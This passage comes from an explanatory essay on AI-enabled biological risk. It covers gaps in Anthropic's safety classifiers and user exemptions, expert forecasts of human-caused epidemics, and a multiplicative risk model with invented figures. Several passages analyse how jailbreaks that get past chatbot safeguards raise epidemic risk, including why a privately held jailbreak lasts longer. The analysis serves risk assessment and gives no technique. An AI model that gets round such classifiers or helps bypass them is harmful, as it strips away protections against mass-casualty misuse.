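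Anthropic thinks this gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it changed its February rating from very low to low and said that similar gaps it doesn't know about are now more likely. Testing how long a classifier withstands attack can't reveal routes where it isn't switched on. Some routes are deliberately left open. In February, one life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users had exemptions after manual vetting.

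"Low" and "very low" have no published numerical meaning, so nobody can check them against events or compare them with a forecast. Anthropic says its February rating would hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. They don't, because open-weight models and some commercial chatbots have weak protections. The rating is therefore an opinion about Anthropic's products only, and someone planning an attack can use other models.

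### Expert forecasts of epidemics caused by people

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The forecasters gave similar answers.

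That is a fivefold increase, or 1.2 percentage points. Since such an epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, the increase means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. If the yearly rates stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 14% instead of about 3%.

Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The 1.5% estimate is not necessarily the current risk, because the participants were imagining a capability that they thought was years away. They may have assumed that a model this good at the test would also be good at many other things that o3 was not. A sensible forecaster who learned how early a model passed might raise the estimate because AI is moving faster than expected, or lower it because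 the test was easier than it looked.

Hong's laboratory trial partly supports the second response, because models as strong as o3 helped novices less than specialists had predicted. Experts can evidently underestimate how soon a model will pass a test but still overestimate how much it will then help a beginner.

Respondents also considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, slightly lower than for the scenario in which AI matched virologists on a test. This is odd, because millions of people able to make a virus would seem far more dangerous than a test result. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that people make only rough estimates of the risk a given capability creates.

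With safeguards, the participants' estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes almost 90% of the increase over the baseline. They assumed that leading models would be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and that major economies would require companies that make DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders. Neither condition holds today. Capable open-weight models are available to anyone, and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out that American screening rules do not bind all private suppliers.

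Screening may also miss some orders. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that checks against a list of known agents will probably miss new sequences designed by AI. But Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* describes a test in which updated screening tools could catch most sequences that current AI tools had disguised. Checking orders against a list is still a serious obstacle for a novice copying a known pathogen, if every supplier does it.

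Events are unlikely to show who is right, because a 2028 without such an epidemic would be almost as consistent with a 1.5% risk as with a 0.3% risk. The forecasts are best read as a careful survey of informed opinion. The forecasters and the companies do agree that safeguards and screening account for much of the difference between a large risk and a small one.

### Whether the danger is exaggerated

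*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review of the research, concluded that the models of the time did "not pose an immediate risk", as quoted in *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The review drew partly on company tests from earlier that year, and by April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its own assessment. Reassuring conclusions about AI can therefore go out of date within months. The arguments behind this one should be considered separately, because some have held up better than others.

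Companies often respond to alarming transcripts by saying that the information is public. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all told the New York Times something like this, according to SFist. The argument is about whether a chatbot's answer adds anything to a search. Zhang's trial showed that beginners can't always find public information, although chatbots gave no advantage once everyone had the key scientific paper. Their argument holds for a single well-known document, but not when the difficulty lies in choosing and combining many sources.

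The companies' own policies limit how far they can rely on the defence that the information is already public. In its risk report, Anthropic assumes that a sufficiently capable model could go well beyond what is on the public internet and raise novices to the level of experts. Anthropic can still call a particular answer harmless, but because it also pays to run classifiers on the same subject, it can't consistently treat public availability as a general reason not to worry.

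A better objection is that laboratory skill is the real barrier. Hong's trial supports this, since few novices finished even with chatbots. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply that people overrate the importance of such tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes teach himself difficult practical work. But making explosives doesn't involve keeping cells alive, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. He also succeeded years before today's chatbots existed, so his case weakens the argument that skill is an absolute barrier but doesn't show that AI removes it.

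GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* identifies three barriers that make an attack by a lone person very unlikely at present: knowing which virus could cause an epidemic, having the laboratory skills, and planning the operation without getting caught. Future AI might help with all three. A chatbot that helped only with planning would look useless in a laboratory trial but could still help someone who already had the skills.

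A further objection is that groups with such skills don't need a chatbot. Anthropic largely agrees for known weapons, which is why its threshold for them focuses on novices. Thezvi replies that making a possible task much easier can still lead more people to attempt it. The objection is weaker for new weapons, which even experts may not know how to make. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Safeguards on a commercial chatbot are unlikely to stop a state, which can run its own models. They could do more against a small group that has one trained biologist but lacks other expertise, a case that falls between the two thresholds.

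Some critics suspect that developers gain from claims of danger, because a model that could help build a weapon sounds powerful and fear of misuse can justify rules that burden smaller or more open competitors. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* notes that the heads of AI companies and think tanks often featured in the media reports that drew governments' attention to the issue. But developers also gain from saying that their products are safe, because a low risk rating lets them release a model. A company interested only in publicity could also avoid using classifiers, which cost money and drive away legitimate users.

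A company can have both motives at once, so it may sound alarmed about AI in general and calm about its own chatbot. The remedy is evidence from people who don't sell the product, such as the UK institute's tests and the forecasting study, although biosecurity specialists have their own reasons to think biosecurity is important. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, gained the power to request an outside review of the risk reports, but it had not done so by August.

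### Multiplying the links

Anthropic's August report, according to thezvi, estimates the risk from new weapons by multiplying three probabilities: that a given group makes a serious attempt (1% to 10%), that the attempt succeeds (1% to 10%), and that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident (5% to 20% per decade). For one group, the product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade. The overall range thezvi quotes, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher, which would be consistent with there being about ten such groups.

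The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, although no single step varies by more than a factor of ten. Thezvi thinks several of the estimates are too low, particularly the one for use, given the history of accidents. Multiplying enough guesses that are each a little low can make almost any outcome look remote. Multiplying is still useful for finding which guess matters most.

The five links from the beginning of the report can go into the same kind of sum. If *N* is the number of tries in a year and *q*₁ to *q*₅ are the chances that each link holds given that the earlier ones do, the expected number of extra harmful events is

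*N* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃ × *q*₄ × *q*₅.

All the numbers in this table are invented. "Fraud" stands for manipulation, because its victims are the easiest to count.

| | Pathogen | Unrest | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries a year | 100 people seeking a weapon | 10,000 people spreading a rumour | 1,000,000 people targeted |
| 1. The chatbot answers | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2. The answer is correct, or fit for purpose | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
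| 3. It adds to the other means available | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4. The person can act on it | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 5. The act has its effect | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Extra events a year | 0.00005 epidemics | 0.144 riots | 360 victims |
| The same if the chatbot always answered | 0.001 epidemics | 0.16 riots | 400 victims |

For the pathogen, the fourth link, whether the person can do the practical work, could change the result more than any other. The estimate is one person in 1,000, but nobody knows the true figure to within a factor of ten. For unrest, the limits are finding an audience and getting it to act, which fits companies' findings that most influence operations have little reach. For fraud, the result depends mainly on whether the chatbot adds anything to what the swindler could already do. If it made the difference every time instead of one time in ten, there would be 3,600 extra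 victims.

Safeguards act mainly on the first link. A jailbreak that always worked would multiply the risk of an epidemic by 20, from 1 in 20,000 a year to 1 in 1,000. If an epidemic killed a million people, the expected toll would rise from 50 deaths a year to 1,000, though nearly every year would have no epidemic. The same jailbreak would increase riots and frauds by only 11%, because the chatbot was already answering nine in ten of those requests.

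Now suppose that much better safeguards let through only one request in 1,000 for all three harms. The frauds would fall to fewer than one a year, and a swindler who got through would harm a few people before the company closed the account. The epidemic risk would fall to one in a million, but one person who got through could still cause the whole disaster. A company can improve its fraud filters by studying their failures, but it has to find the flaws in its biology filter before anyone uses them to cause an epidemic.

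The invented figures give a risk far below the forecasters' extra 1.2 percentage points. To reach the forecasters' figure, the chatbot would have to answer every request and about one person in 83, instead of one in 1,000, would have to complete the practical work. In Hong's trial, about one in 20 of the novices with chatbots completed the core tasks, but they had an equipped laboratory and harmless materials. The forecasters' figure is therefore high but not absurd, and it would be easier to reach if more than 100 people tried.

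The table also uses the same odds of practical success for everyone who gets an answer. Someone persistent enough to find a jailbreak may well be more persistent in the laboratory too, just as success in Hong's trial tended to go to the same people. If the five who got answers each had a 1 in 100 chance of completing the work, the epidemic risk would be 1 in 2,000 a year, ten times the table's figure.

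A jailbreak that only one person knows may work for months, whereas one that thousands share may stop working the same day. If Anthropic is right that a novice needs help throughout a long project, the private jailbreak poses the greater pathogen risk. But a jailbreak that lasts only an afternoon still leaves enough time to write a false rumour or a batch of scam messages.
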